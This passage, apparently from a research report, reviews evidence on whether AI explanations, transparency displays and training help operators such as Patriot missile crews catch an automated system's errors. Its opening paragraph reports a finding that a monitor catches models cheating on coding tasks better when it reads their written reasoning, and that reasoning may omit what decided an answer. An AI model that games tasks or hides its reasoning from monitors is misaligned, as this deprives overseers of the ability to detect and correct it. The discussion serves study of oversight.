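A model's written reasoning is still worth reading. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* reports that a monitoring model caught far more cheating on coding tasks when it could read another model's reasoning than when it saw only that model's actions and outputs. Reasoning that mentions a shortcut is good evidence of a problem, but finding no mention of one is only weak evidence that there is no problem.

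### Speed and unfamiliar inputs

A crew has a minute at most to use any of these tools, and it needs them most on inputs unlike the training data.

| Tool | Work for the computer | On an unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient heat map | About one extra pass through the network | Shows what the network is sensitive to, not whether that makes sense |
| SHAP or LIME | Often hundreds or thousands of runs | Altered copies may be stranger still, and tools may disagree |
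| Counterfactual | A search over many runs | Can be checked, but may describe an impossible object |
| Confidence score | Almost none | Can be high and wrong |
| Out-of-distribution warning | Usually little | Can detect that the input is new, not that the label is wrong |
| Written reasoning | Seconds or longer | May omit what decided the answer |

Computing time is the easier problem. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that LIME takes more computing time than versions of SHAP built for particular models, because it has to fit a new model for every case. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trained a separate network to draw heat maps directly, and its maps matched or beat those from methods that run a new optimisation for each image. However, a network trained to explain may also fail on unfamiliar images, so the crew would have to question both that network and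 the model it explains.

A 200-word explanation takes 48 seconds to read at 250 words a minute, and the crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute by the longest estimate. A single warning light, or the speed at which the system would have changed its label, is short enough to be useful, but an operator must already know how to respond to it.

None of the tools in the table checks whether the label is correct. If a classifier labels an airliner a missile because of its speed, a perfectly faithful explanation will show that speed was the reason. The crew can diagnose the error only if it also knows that the speed reading is false, or that a friendly aircraft can fly that fast.

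### What developers have found

The best evidence for these tools comes from people who had time to investigate what the tools showed. Adebayo and colleagues recount that in 2016 the inventors of LIME used it to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used heat maps to discover that another classifier identified horses partly by a photographer's tag in the corner of the pictures.

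If an explanation tool highlights the snow around a wolf, a developer can paste the wolf onto grass and see whether the label changes. This checks the explanation against the model's behavior, so it can make up for a tool that is only sometimes faithful. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a test on chest X-rays in which seven heat-map methods did significantly worse than radiologists. Such results are often misread, because a map that misses the diseased area may be unfaithful or may correctly show that the network used something else, and only further experiments can show which.

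Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, concludes that explanations mainly help designers and fault investigators, and are far less relevant to those who use a weapon. He worries that armed forces will treat an explanation feature as a formality and neglect training. In his later paper on handlers, he adds that soldiers often have little opportunity to seek outside help. Explanation tools can still benefit a crew indirectly. If developers use them before deployment and find that a classifier responds to forest tracks, they can retrain it or warn every crew about the weakness.

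Wood's standard is that users should be able to predict when a system will work and when it will not. This requires them to know how reliable the system is, but not to diagnose its failures.

### Models built to be readable

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that developers should stop explaining opaque models used for high-stakes decisions and build readable ones instead. An explanation that matched an opaque model in every case could replace the model. Any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases, and users cannot tell which. Rudin also argued that, contrary to common belief, readable models need not be less accurate, especially when the data consist of a modest number of meaningful measurements.

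Radar tracks may fit that description. Training could produce a short score sheet that gives a track 3 points for high speed, 2 for a steep descent and 1 for no IFF reply, and labels it a missile at 4 points or more. A fast, steeply falling object that answers IFF gets 5 points. The crew can see that it would have only 2 without the speed reading, so a wrong speed would make the label wrong. They can also spend weeks before a battle working out which friendly aircraft might reach 4 points, so they don't have to do it during an engagement.

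Photographs are harder to explain because a single pixel means nothing by itself. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents HiT, a vision model designed to show how much each patch of an image contributed to the label. Its maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights, as they should. But if a patch contains both a lorry and a forest track, an operator still can't tell from the map which one the model used.

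A readable model can be a bad one. Patriot's criteria for identifying missiles, for example, were explicit but too broad. Someone still has to look for such weaknesses and tell the crews about them.

If a readable model turns out to be less accurate, an armed force has to decide how much accuracy it can give up. Suppose an opaque classifier mislabels 10 friendly flights in 100,000 and its crews catch none of the errors, while a readable one mislabels 15. The readable classifier leaves fewer uncaught errors only if its crews catch more than 5 of its 15 errors.

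## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

People can make more correct decisions with a decision aid that provides explanations and still catch fewer of the aid's errors. Many experiments on explanations would not show this, because they report only the share of decisions that people got right.

Suppose an aid gives advice in 200 yes-or-no cases and is wrong in 20 of them. Without explanations, people accept 85 per cent of its right advice and 50 per cent of its wrong advice. With explanations, they accept 95 per cent of the right advice and 70 per cent of the wrong. Anyone who rejects wrong advice on a yes-or-no question gets the right answer. These numbers are invented, but they show how the two measures can move apart:

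| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, out of 180 | 153 | 171 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 20 | 10 | 6 |
| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 163 | 177 |

Accuracy rises from 81.5 to 88.5 per cent, while the number of errors caught falls from 10 to 6. Someone who accepted all the advice without reading it would be more accurate still, with 180 correct decisions, but would catch no errors.

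This can happen with any aid that is right more than half the time. If the aid is right with probability p, and explanations make people more likely to accept any advice by an amount x, they gain px on right advice and lose (1 − p)x on wrong advice. Their accuracy changes by:

px − (1 − p)x = (2p − 1)x

If an aid is right 90 per cent of the time, a 10-point rise in how often people accept its advice raises their accuracy by 8 points, even if the explanations contain nothing useful.

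Overall accuracy still matters. In the example, explanations lead people to reject 18 fewer pieces of correct advice but miss 4 more errors, so they do harm overall only if missing an error is more than 4.5 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice. In missile defence, either mistake can kill people. But an armed force that relies on its crews to check a system needs to know how many errors they catch, and overall accuracy doesn't measure that.

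### Experiments with reviews and exam questions

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, a 2020 experiment, compared people who had no help, people who saw an AI's predictions, and people who saw predictions with explanations. The predictions tended to improve decisions, but the explanations added no particular benefit.

Some other early experiments looked more favourable because people did better with explained advice than alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that in almost all of these, the AI would have done better without the person. In one, people sorting real hotel reviews from fake ones were right 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. When an AI is that much better than its users, any explanation that makes them agree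 with it more often looks like a success.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance exam for American law schools. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the LSAT questions. Some workers saw only its recommendation and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted words, chosen either by the tool LIME or by one of the researchers. For the LSAT, the researchers wrote a short argument for each answer, including the wrong ones.

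On beer reviews, workers were right 82 per cent of the time alone, 89 per cent when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and 88 per cent when LIME's highlighting explained the recommendation. No type of explanation made workers significantly more accurate than the recommendation and confidence score did in any of the three tasks. Explaining the AI's preferred answer helped workers when that answer was right, but made them do worse on beer reviews and the LSAT when it was wrong.

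The exception was book reviews, where workers who saw explanations did about 5 per cent better when the AI was wrong than workers who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's errors were on reviews that people found easy, so workers could see the mistakes themselves and may have learned to rely on the AI less. Explanations might also help an analyst with a clear photograph, but probably not a crew with only a track.

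The researchers also tried adding the case for the AI's second most likely answer whenever its confidence was low. Workers then agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. The reviews should have been a favourable test, because seven of the AI's eight errors on each set of reviews were in the half where its confidence was lower. But workers who doubted the AI still had to find the right answer, and they got no warning about errors the AI made with high confidence.

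### Reviews of many experiments

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) combined results from nine articles. To compare different experiments, it divided the difference between groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. People who had AI advice with explanations scored 0.59 standard deviations higher than people with no help, but only 0.07 higher than people who had AI advice without explanations. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 0.07 difference ran from −0.15 to 0.30, so the explanations may have had no effect.

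Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, reviewed 27 articles and found that adding explanations to AI advice improved task performance by 0.09 standard deviations. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, this is a gain of about one percentage point. The benefit was largest in experiments with a high risk of bias, at 0.28 standard deviations, and was a non-significant 0.05 in those with a low risk. Haag found no significant difference between explanations that attribute the advice to input features, counterfactuals, and explanations that show similar examples.

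Two reviews compare people working with AI against whichever of the two does better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered over 100 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two by 0.23 standard deviations. Combining them improved results where people did better alone and worsened them where the AI did. Most of those systems were not generative AI, but *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, found a shortfall there too. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone by 0.35.

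The 2026 analysis also found that people with AI help outperformed people working alone by a wider margin when the AI gave explanations. This is the most favourable result in any of these reviews, but it does not show that explanations caused the larger gains, because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. Explanations could also have produced this result by making people accept more advice from an AI that was usually right. None of the four reviews counts how many of the AI's errors people caught.

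DARPA funded a large programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, and its managers were more positive in their 2021 retrospective. They reported that users preferred systems with explanations, and that some research teams had found explanations most helpful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. They also said that explanations helped only when the task was hard enough for people to need them, and could hurt performance if they took too much effort to interpret. The finding about wrong answers is encouraging for weapon crews, but it came from teams that were mostly testing their own methods.

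### Explanations that people can check

Explanations may help in some experiments and not in others because only some of them let people check the AI's answer. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of an AI that says there is a way through a maze. A person given only this answer must either trust it or solve the maze. If the AI also highlights a path, the person can trace it in a few seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. This check works even if the AI did not use that path to reach its answer, so Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness to the AI's reasoning largely irrelevant to such decisions. They accept that a faithful explanation may still help developers find faults in a model.

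Researchers sorted 29 tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's recommendation. Only five did, and in all five, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did no better than the stronger of the two alone. In the remaining three, the pair did better than either alone, but people did just as well when they saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, without the explanation.

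The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known, without an independent measure of how easy an explanation was to check. For instance, they class the LSAT arguments in Bansal and colleagues' experiment as impossible to verify, although a careful reader can compare an argument with the short text it discusses. Perrow's critics made a similar objection to his categories of complexity and coupling.

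A check may also be able to confirm an answer but not rule it out. If the highlighted path crosses a wall, the person knows that this path fails but not whether the maze can be solved. Similarly, a crew that finds a mistake in the reasons for a "missile" label still doesn't know what the object is.

A checkable explanation is useful to a crew because of the evidence it gives about the target, such as an independent radar's speed reading shown beside a label that depends on speed. Alpha Battery's officers held their fire in 2003 because of flight data, though they had no explanation of how Patriot had chosen its label. A message that a label depends on a missing IFF reply would help most if it also showed whether the ship's own IFF was working.

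### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now argue for almost any answer, so explanations take much less work to produce than when researchers wrote them by hand. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that the model was right on six and wrong on four. A quarter of the participants saw only its answers, and another quarter saw its answers and its written reasoning.

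With the reasoning, people agreed with 89.2 per cent of the model's right answers, compared with 62.5 per cent without it. When the model was wrong, they chose the correct answer 47.5 per cent of the time with the reasoning and 27.5 per cent without it. Their overall accuracy with the reasoning was 72.5 per cent, higher than the model's 60 per cent. This is the clearest case among these experiments of explanations helping people both to accept right advice and to correct wrong advice. People could check each argument against the question in front of them, as Fok and Weld would recommend.

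The result needs to be replicated because each group had only 20 people. Cohen and colleagues also report identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from errors, which may be a copying mistake, so the recovery result is less certain. Even with the reasoning, people failed to correct more than half of the model's errors.

There was no sign that written explanations helped people catch an AI's errors on visual puzzles. The researchers asked another 100 people to work out the missing panel in a pattern, again with an AI that was right on six of ten. People who read explanations by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, corrected 16.2 per cent of its errors. Those who saw a different model's probabilities for each possible answer corrected 37.5 per cent. The differences among the four AI-supported groups were not quite statistically significant, and the use of different models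 complicates the comparison.

Data from the puzzle experiment also show how accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors. Cohen and colleagues calculated the effect of letting the system overrule people whenever its top answer was well ahead of its second. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5 to 69.5 per cent, but the share of errors corrected would have fallen from 37.5 to 31.2 per cent.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on used-car prices. Its 240 participants each judged 16 listings, with advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. Adding written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Overall accuracy rose by about three points, but none of the gain came from catching errors.

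Mishra and colleagues also told some participants what the AI had concluded from the photographs alone and from the car's specifications alone. The researchers had arranged the listings so that the final advice was right equally often whether or not the two conclusions agreed, but people still treated agreement as evidence that the advice was right. When they could see that the conclusions agreed, they accepted right advice more often (80.0 per cent of the time instead of 70.8) and rejected wrong advice less often (25.0 per cent instead of 37.5). Seeing that the conclusions disagreed had almost no effect on either rate.

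Both conclusions came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake, just as Patriot batteries confirmed one another's false track in 2003. A targeting aid that lists an image match and a radio intercept as separate reasons could mislead analysts in the same way if one model interpreted both.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found something similar when teams answered questions with help from AI. Teams that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one only 1.7 per cent of the time, but the rate rose above 10 per cent when AI systems agreed on a wrong answer. The features people trusted in an explanation also differed from those that predicted a correct answer. A team's skill at answering questions did not predict how well it used the AI's help, so an expert crew may not be good at judging an AI's explanations.

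Showing people more than one possible answer has also had mixed results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions where a model had low confidence, which are the ones a system would most likely pass to a person. Seeing the model's top two answers improved people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

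### Transparent aids for uncrewed vehicles

The most favourable evidence for weapon crews comes from simulations in which people send uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles or boats on missions. Researchers in this field usually call an automated aid's explanations "transparency". Many use a three-level scheme by Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory. At the lowest level, the aid displays its goals and proposed actions. The next level adds its reasoning, and the highest adds predicted outcomes.

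Mercado, Chen and colleagues found that people used an aid more accurately when it was more transparent, with no loss of speed or increase in workload. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, also describes an experiment in which people accepted more correct proposals and rejected more incorrect ones as transparency increased. So transparent aids can help people catch errors, at least in some simulations.

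Later work by Shayne Loft's group in Australia has mostly found the benefit only when the advice is right. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two vehicles on each of 200 missions, with 25 seconds for each choice. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle, along with conditions such as rain on the route. An aid recommended the right vehicle 75 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, it had left out one of these conditions or miscalculated its effect.

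On half of the missions, the aid showed little more than the weight it gave each factor. On the other half, it also showed its calculations as bar charts, with a symbol for each condition it had counted and the amount it had added or subtracted. If the map showed rain but the chart had no symbol for it, the student could see that the aid had left rain out of its calculations.

| | Low transparency | High transparency |
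|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

These rates amount to about 82.5 correct choices per 100 missions with low transparency and 86.5 with high. The students had chosen correctly about 83 per cent of the time in practice without the aid, so with the charts they probably did better than either they or the aid would have done alone. They also decided faster and reported less workload. They caught about as many errors with high transparency as with low, whereas in the invented example people caught fewer. They still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice.

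This is a problem for Fok and Weld's argument, because the charts did let students verify the advice. One possible reason is that the map already contained everything students needed to find the answer, so the charts mainly saved effort. Another is that people do not always use a check when they have one. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that people may not always process the extra information well enough to test the advice.

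Half of the students also saw whether the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, and knew that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent. The labels made no overall difference to how well they used the aid. They rejected 74 per cent of wrong advice when the aid was somewhat confident, but only 64 per cent when it was highly confident. The labels therefore moved their attention towards doubtful cases and away from the confident errors that are hardest to catch.

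People may also catch fewer of an aid's errors when it is more reliable. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people 120 missions each with an aid that was right either 65 or 90 per cent of the time. The aid always displayed its reasoning, and a more transparent version also showed how it had calculated each score. With that version, people made correct decisions in 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18.0, but they rejected wrong advice no more often. They rejected 76 per cent of the wrong advice when the more transparent aid was less reliable and 65 per cent when it was more reliable. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the calculations less closely when the aid was usually right. Real weapon systems are meant to be right much more often than 90 per cent of the time,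 so their crews may have even less reason to examine the calculations.

Other results range from no benefit to harm. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which more transparency made people reject wrong advice less often and get worse at telling wrong advice from right. In an experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), more transparency sped up decisions but did not make them more accurate. When the researchers pooled their group's experiments, however, transparency did improve accuracy, reduce workload and save time. There is therefore fairly good evidence that transparent displays make people faster and more accurate, but much weaker evidence that people use them to catch errors.

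### Time pressure and thinking first

The charts in these simulations saved time, even though they added information. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to the charts' symbols and graphs, since text displays may give people more to process. Participants in that experiment had up to a minute, whereas a crew may have only seconds to act. The recorded times also cover only correct decisions, so they don't show how long people spent on cases where they accepted an error.

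Transparency does not seem to offset the accuracy people lose under high time pressure or when they have other tasks to do at the same time, according to earlier work cited in the 2025 article by Tatasciore and colleagues. A Patriot crew may face both during an attack. In the article's own experiments, people could also choose for each mission whether to see the more detailed display. They chose it on 41 per cent of missions, more often when a mission seemed difficult but no more often when the researchers raised the penalty for a mistake. Having the choice did not improve their decisions.

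A different approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept advice, for example by asking for their own answer first. According to Mishra and colleagues, it makes people less likely to accept wrong advice but takes more effort.

People may use an AI's explanation poorly even when they decide on their own answer first. In Cohen and colleagues' first experiment, 27 people answered visual puzzles, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when they saw the AI's answer, then fell slightly to 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the AI's answer but rose after the explanation. People who were more confident in their first answers were less likely to switch to the AI's, so they would tend to keep those answers whether they were right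 or wrong.

Withholding the recommendation also forces people to think. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues compared people who managed uncrewed vehicles with and without recommendations. People without recommendations seemed to examine the extra information more closely, but they decided more slowly and less accurately. The extra information improved decisions only for people who also had a recommendation.

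An intelligence analyst who has several minutes per target could describe a building before seeing the software's label for it, which would at least record what the analyst saw independently. An air defence crew has only seconds for the whole decision, including any classification of its own, and would often be working from the same radar data as the system. Cognitive forcing is therefore a more realistic safeguard for targeting aids than for missile defence.

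### What the experiments measured

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI, stresses that trusting an aid differs from being able to tell its right advice from its wrong advice. A person can reject wrong advice without being able to diagnose why the system gave it.

| What researchers measured | Examples | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|
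| Trust or confidence | Tatasciore and colleagues; Cohen and colleagues, puzzles in three steps | Higher trust in one, and higher confidence without better answers in the other |
| Accuracy | Schemmer and colleagues; Haag | Little or no average gain over unexplained advice |
| Rejecting or correcting wrong advice | Bansal and colleagues; Mishra and colleagues; Tatasciore and colleagues; Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | Usually no gain and sometimes a loss, with gains on book reviews and the LSAT |
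| Diagnosis during a live failure | None; Gegoff and colleagues come closest | Not measured separately |

Gegoff and colleagues came closest because they asked people to judge the aid's information as well as its advice. On some missions, the aid made a mistake too small to change its recommendation. To get these missions right, people had to accept the recommended vehicle and report that the information behind it was wrong. Across all missions where the recommendation was correct, people judged both the recommendation and the information correctly on 94 per cent with the more transparent display and on 88 per cent with the less transparent one. But most of these missions contained no mistake, so the figures do not show how many of the small mistakes people found.

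When the recommendation was wrong, participants scored by choosing the other vehicle. Nobody asked them what the aid had overlooked or miscalculated, so someone who rejected the advice on a hunch scored the same as someone who had found the fault. The researchers had also told everyone beforehand which kinds of mistake the aid could make, and the map contained the facts needed to find them. The crew that fired on the Tornado had no list of possible errors, and nothing on its screen showed that the aircraft's transponder had failed.

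## Trials of training for operators

The crew that fired on the Tornado had no list of possible errors. Training could give crews such a list, but how much the training helps during a live failure depends on what it teaches.

Training for people who supervise automation can have three aims: practising procedures, learning how the system works, and learning where it fails. Practising procedures makes a crew faster at written steps, such as setting up a radar or opening a display. Knowing how the system works helps the crew reason about cases that no procedure covers. A crew that knows where the system fails knows which of its labels to check.

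After the 2003 shootdowns, the Army board criticised "rote drills", by which it meant training that stopped at procedures. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, explain that air defence units taught air battles much as they taught soldiers to pack up and move a battery. Moving a battery follows a fixed sequence, and an instructor can time each step, but in an air battle the right next step depends on what the crew thinks is happening. A trainee could therefore meet the standard for every task and still be "clueless" about how to fight the battle.

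The drills also covered too few types of target. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years. Some of the skills they needed to keep track of friendly and enemy aircraft had atrophied, which left them poorly prepared to notice when the system showed an aircraft with a missile symbol.

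Crews still need to learn procedures, because a crew with ten seconds to act cannot stop to remember how to call up a track's speed. Hawley and colleagues wanted crews to master routine operations first, then go beyond them.

### The 2006 proposals

The 2006 proposals centered on deliberate practice, in which trainees work on specific weaknesses for a long time while an expert watches and corrects them. An instructor would explain after an exercise why each decision was good or bad, so that trainees could correct their mental models as well as their actions. In much of the training that Hawley and colleagues had seen in Patriot units, crews instead ran through a simulated battle with little supervision and learned little from it.

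The simulated battles had to be hard, with ambiguous tracks and surprises. Crews would make mistakes, rehearse past failures and try to imagine new ones. They would also need a steady supply of new scenarios, because trainees recognise a scenario after about three uses and begin to game it. Crews would train as teams. The US Navy had also concluded that team training was necessary, after more than ten years of research prompted by the Vincennes shootdown.

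Hawley and colleagues also wanted the Army to be "brutally honest" about Patriot's reliability. Testers would push the system until it failed, work out why, and tell crews about the failures and their causes. Knowing the causes would help crews most with diagnosis, because they would know what to look for. But Hawley and colleagues doubted whether well-prepared operators could adjust their trust correctly from one situation to the next, and called for more research.

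All this takes time. The report cites an estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity. At 40 hours a week, that is 125 weeks. Hawley and colleagues compared how long different organisations took to qualify people for similar jobs:

| Job | Approximate time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | As little as 8 months |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | As little as 9 months |
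| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months |
| US air traffic controller, en route centre | 28 to 40 months |

The American figures somewhat overstate the training. More than half of the enlisted operators' 19-week course covered maintenance, which left less than ten weeks for air battles. The Israeli total includes time working in a unit, but trainees spent much of that time in junior roles. Any qualified Israeli operator who failed a periodic exam was taken off alert duty.

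The comparison shows that longer preparation is feasible, but the report gives no error rates for the Israeli crews, so the comparison doesn't show that longer preparation makes crews better at catching false labels. The 5,000-hour estimate comes from research on expertise in general, not air defence. Still, a soldier probably could not get much expert correction on difficult air battles in less than ten weeks of classes and a few months in a unit.

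Under the proposals, operators would also have spent longer as apprentices and then stayed in the job, much as the Army's warrant officer pilots keep flying while other officers move into staff posts and command. Hawley and colleagues were not sure the Army's personnel system could accommodate this.

### The 2007 trial

Hawley carried out a trial of new unit training with Mares, Fallin and Wallet, and reported it in *Reconfigurable tactical operations simulator (RTOS) operational demonstration in 5-52 Air Defense Artillery* (2007). He appears to describe the same trial in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The Army had a facility where Patriot crews could practise with every link in the chain of command, but many arrived needing remedial lessons first because the training mode built into Patriot's own equipment had not prepared them.

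The trial was meant to fill that gap. Soldiers from an operational Patriot unit trained on separate simulators with new lessons, taught by experienced soldiers. Deliberate practice was the most important part of the design. Hawley's team wanted to show what such training would look like, find out how well it worked, and see how soldiers received it. The results were positive on all three counts, according to the article.

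However, the article does not report scores, the number of participants or any comparison with a crew that spent the same time on ordinary training. Any improvement might have come from the simulators, the instructors, the method or simply the extra practice. The team was also evaluating its own proposal. Hawley himself called the trial "a tentative first step".

The Army then adopted the easier half of the team's reforms, the extra simulators, which units could buy. There was little follow-up on deliberate practice, which the team considered the most important reform. In 2012 the Army's air defence school in Oklahoma opened another new Patriot simulator. Sherman (2012), in *Simulator helps ADA students train for fight*, quotes an explanation linking it to the lessons of 2003. A better simulator can help, but Armed Forces Journal points to more than 50 years of military research in which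 how the teaching was designed often mattered more than the equipment.

This imbalance had an administrative cause. When a test exposes a fault in equipment, the manager responsible has to produce a plan for fixing it before the Army releases the system. Hawley found that the Army's evaluators believed they had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands in charge of training. They could report that crews were not ready, but nobody had to reply.

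### A decision trainer for Patriot crews

*Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) reports a later Army trial in much more detail. It describes a desktop program meant to teach new operators how experts think. The program shows an imaginary air battle over the south-eastern United States as a series of still radar pictures, each with a page of information about the tracks. The trainee decides what to do and picks the facts that mattered most. The program then compares these choices with those of a panel of experienced Patriot soldiers.

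Twenty soldiers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, worked through five training modules in one session, which averaged a little over two hours. They scored 76 per cent on the introductory module, 64 per cent on the next and between 42 and 53 per cent on the three advanced ones. Scores fell as the modules got harder, but they do not show whether the soldiers learned anything.

The evidence of learning comes from the soldiers' own ratings. After the session, they rated their skills as they had been before it and as they were now. The ratings rose significantly in six of 11 areas, most of which involved anticipating events and setting priorities. For countering a wrongly classified track, the average rose from 3.72 to 4.33 on a scale from 0 to 7, which Graves and colleagues did not count as significant. The study had no comparison group and did not test the soldiers later on new problems. People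 who have just finished a course may also overestimate how much it taught them.

The program left out some of what diagnosis requires. It put all the relevant data on one page, so soldiers did not practise searching for evidence, and it rewarded good decisions rather than fast ones. Its feedback told soldiers whether they agreed with experts, and some disputed the experts' reasoning. Graves and colleagues argue that such problems have no absolutely correct answer, which is reasonable for a question such as which of several attackers to engage first. But whether a track is a missile does have a correct answer, and a trainer programmed with that answer could score soldiers against it.

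Fourteen of the 20 soldiers said their earlier training had often or always required them to analyse data to counter wrong classifications, while three said it never had. This fits Hawley's account of the changes after 2003, when the Army accepted that Patriot is sometimes wrong, added incidents like those in Iraq to its courses, and taught trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject a label. A soldier who knows how to make that query has a much better chance of repeating Alpha Battery's 2003 diagnosis.

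### Letting trainees experience failures

Telling people that an automated aid can fail may affect them less than letting them see it fail. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids*. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. Participants could check each diagnosis by looking up the relevant readings. All knew the aid might be wrong, but only some experienced its rare failures during training.

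Those who had experienced failures in training checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, but often still incompletely. The experiment did not establish that the training reduced the more serious error of acting on a false diagnosis. People who made that error tended to be the ones who checked least, so better checking should help, but 24 people are too few to measure a change in an error that only some of them make.

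This is one of the few training experiments in which participants had to diagnose a fault to check the aid. They could look up readings that would contradict a false diagnosis. A missile crew could do the same if it can see a track's speed and height, but not if it sees only the track's label. The aid also had ordinary programmed behaviour. Seeing one wrong diagnosis might make people more careful in general without helping them predict where a learned system will fail next.

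### Teaching people when to rely on a learned system

Researchers have tried to teach people directly when to rely on an AI, in a short course they usually call onboarding. In *Teaching Humans When to Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022), an algorithm chose a small set of teaching examples, each representing a group of similar cases in which people should either follow the AI or ignore it. Online workers answered questions about written passages, saw whether they had been right to rely on the AI, and wrote down what they had learned.

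Workers who drew the right lessons from the examples did better on later questions, but they may have been better at the task to begin with. The result also shows that the lesson of an example isn't always obvious. A crew that sees a classifier mistake one lorry for a launcher could conclude that it fails on lorries, on forest tracks or on photographs taken at dusk.

In 2023 Mozannar and another group of colleagues tested written lessons in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. An algorithm searched for groups of cases where people relied on the AI too much or too little, and a language model described each group. For an AI that classifies aerial images, a rule might be "check the label yourself when the vehicle is under trees". The training made people more accurate at spotting traffic lights in road images, but it did not reliably help them answer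 exam-style questions.

The AI models in both experiments are several generations old, so their error rates are out of date, but the teaching method is still relevant and suits systems that change often. After an update, a computer could search the new version's test results and produce a revised list of weak spots within hours, whereas a crew would need months of experience to find them.

However, the rules can cover only weaknesses that appear in the test cases. The rule "check labels under trees" helps an analyst who can examine the photograph, but an air defence crew told that "labels are less reliable during jamming" still needs some way to check each track.

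The 2025 test of West Point cadets does not settle whether such teaching works for soldiers, because nobody had assigned some cadets to take a course and others to go without one.

### What makes expertise learnable

Practice does not always produce expertise. Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for reliable intuition. The environment must be predictable, and people must have a good chance to learn its patterns, which requires repeated practice and prompt, clear feedback. They trusted the intuitions of experienced firefighters and nurses more than those of stock pickers or long-range political forecasters.

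Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. In one story, a physician in the early 1900s had intuitions about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, which gave them the disease and seemed to prove him right. Echo Battery's screen gave similarly misleading feedback in 2003, when it showed that a target had been destroyed. The target was an American fighter, but a crew that learned only from its console would have counted the shot as a success.

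Part of a Patriot operator's job meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions quite well. Missiles and aircraft obey physical laws, so their speeds, heights and paths differ in regular ways. In a simulator, an instructor can show an operator hundreds of tracks and give the right answer each time. There is no obvious reason operators could not become expert at judging whether a track's flight data fit its label.

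Learning from false labels in real operations is much harder. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, there would have been only about four false missile labels over Iraq, so most crews would have seen none. Crews that did see one might not have learned for days, if ever, that it was false.

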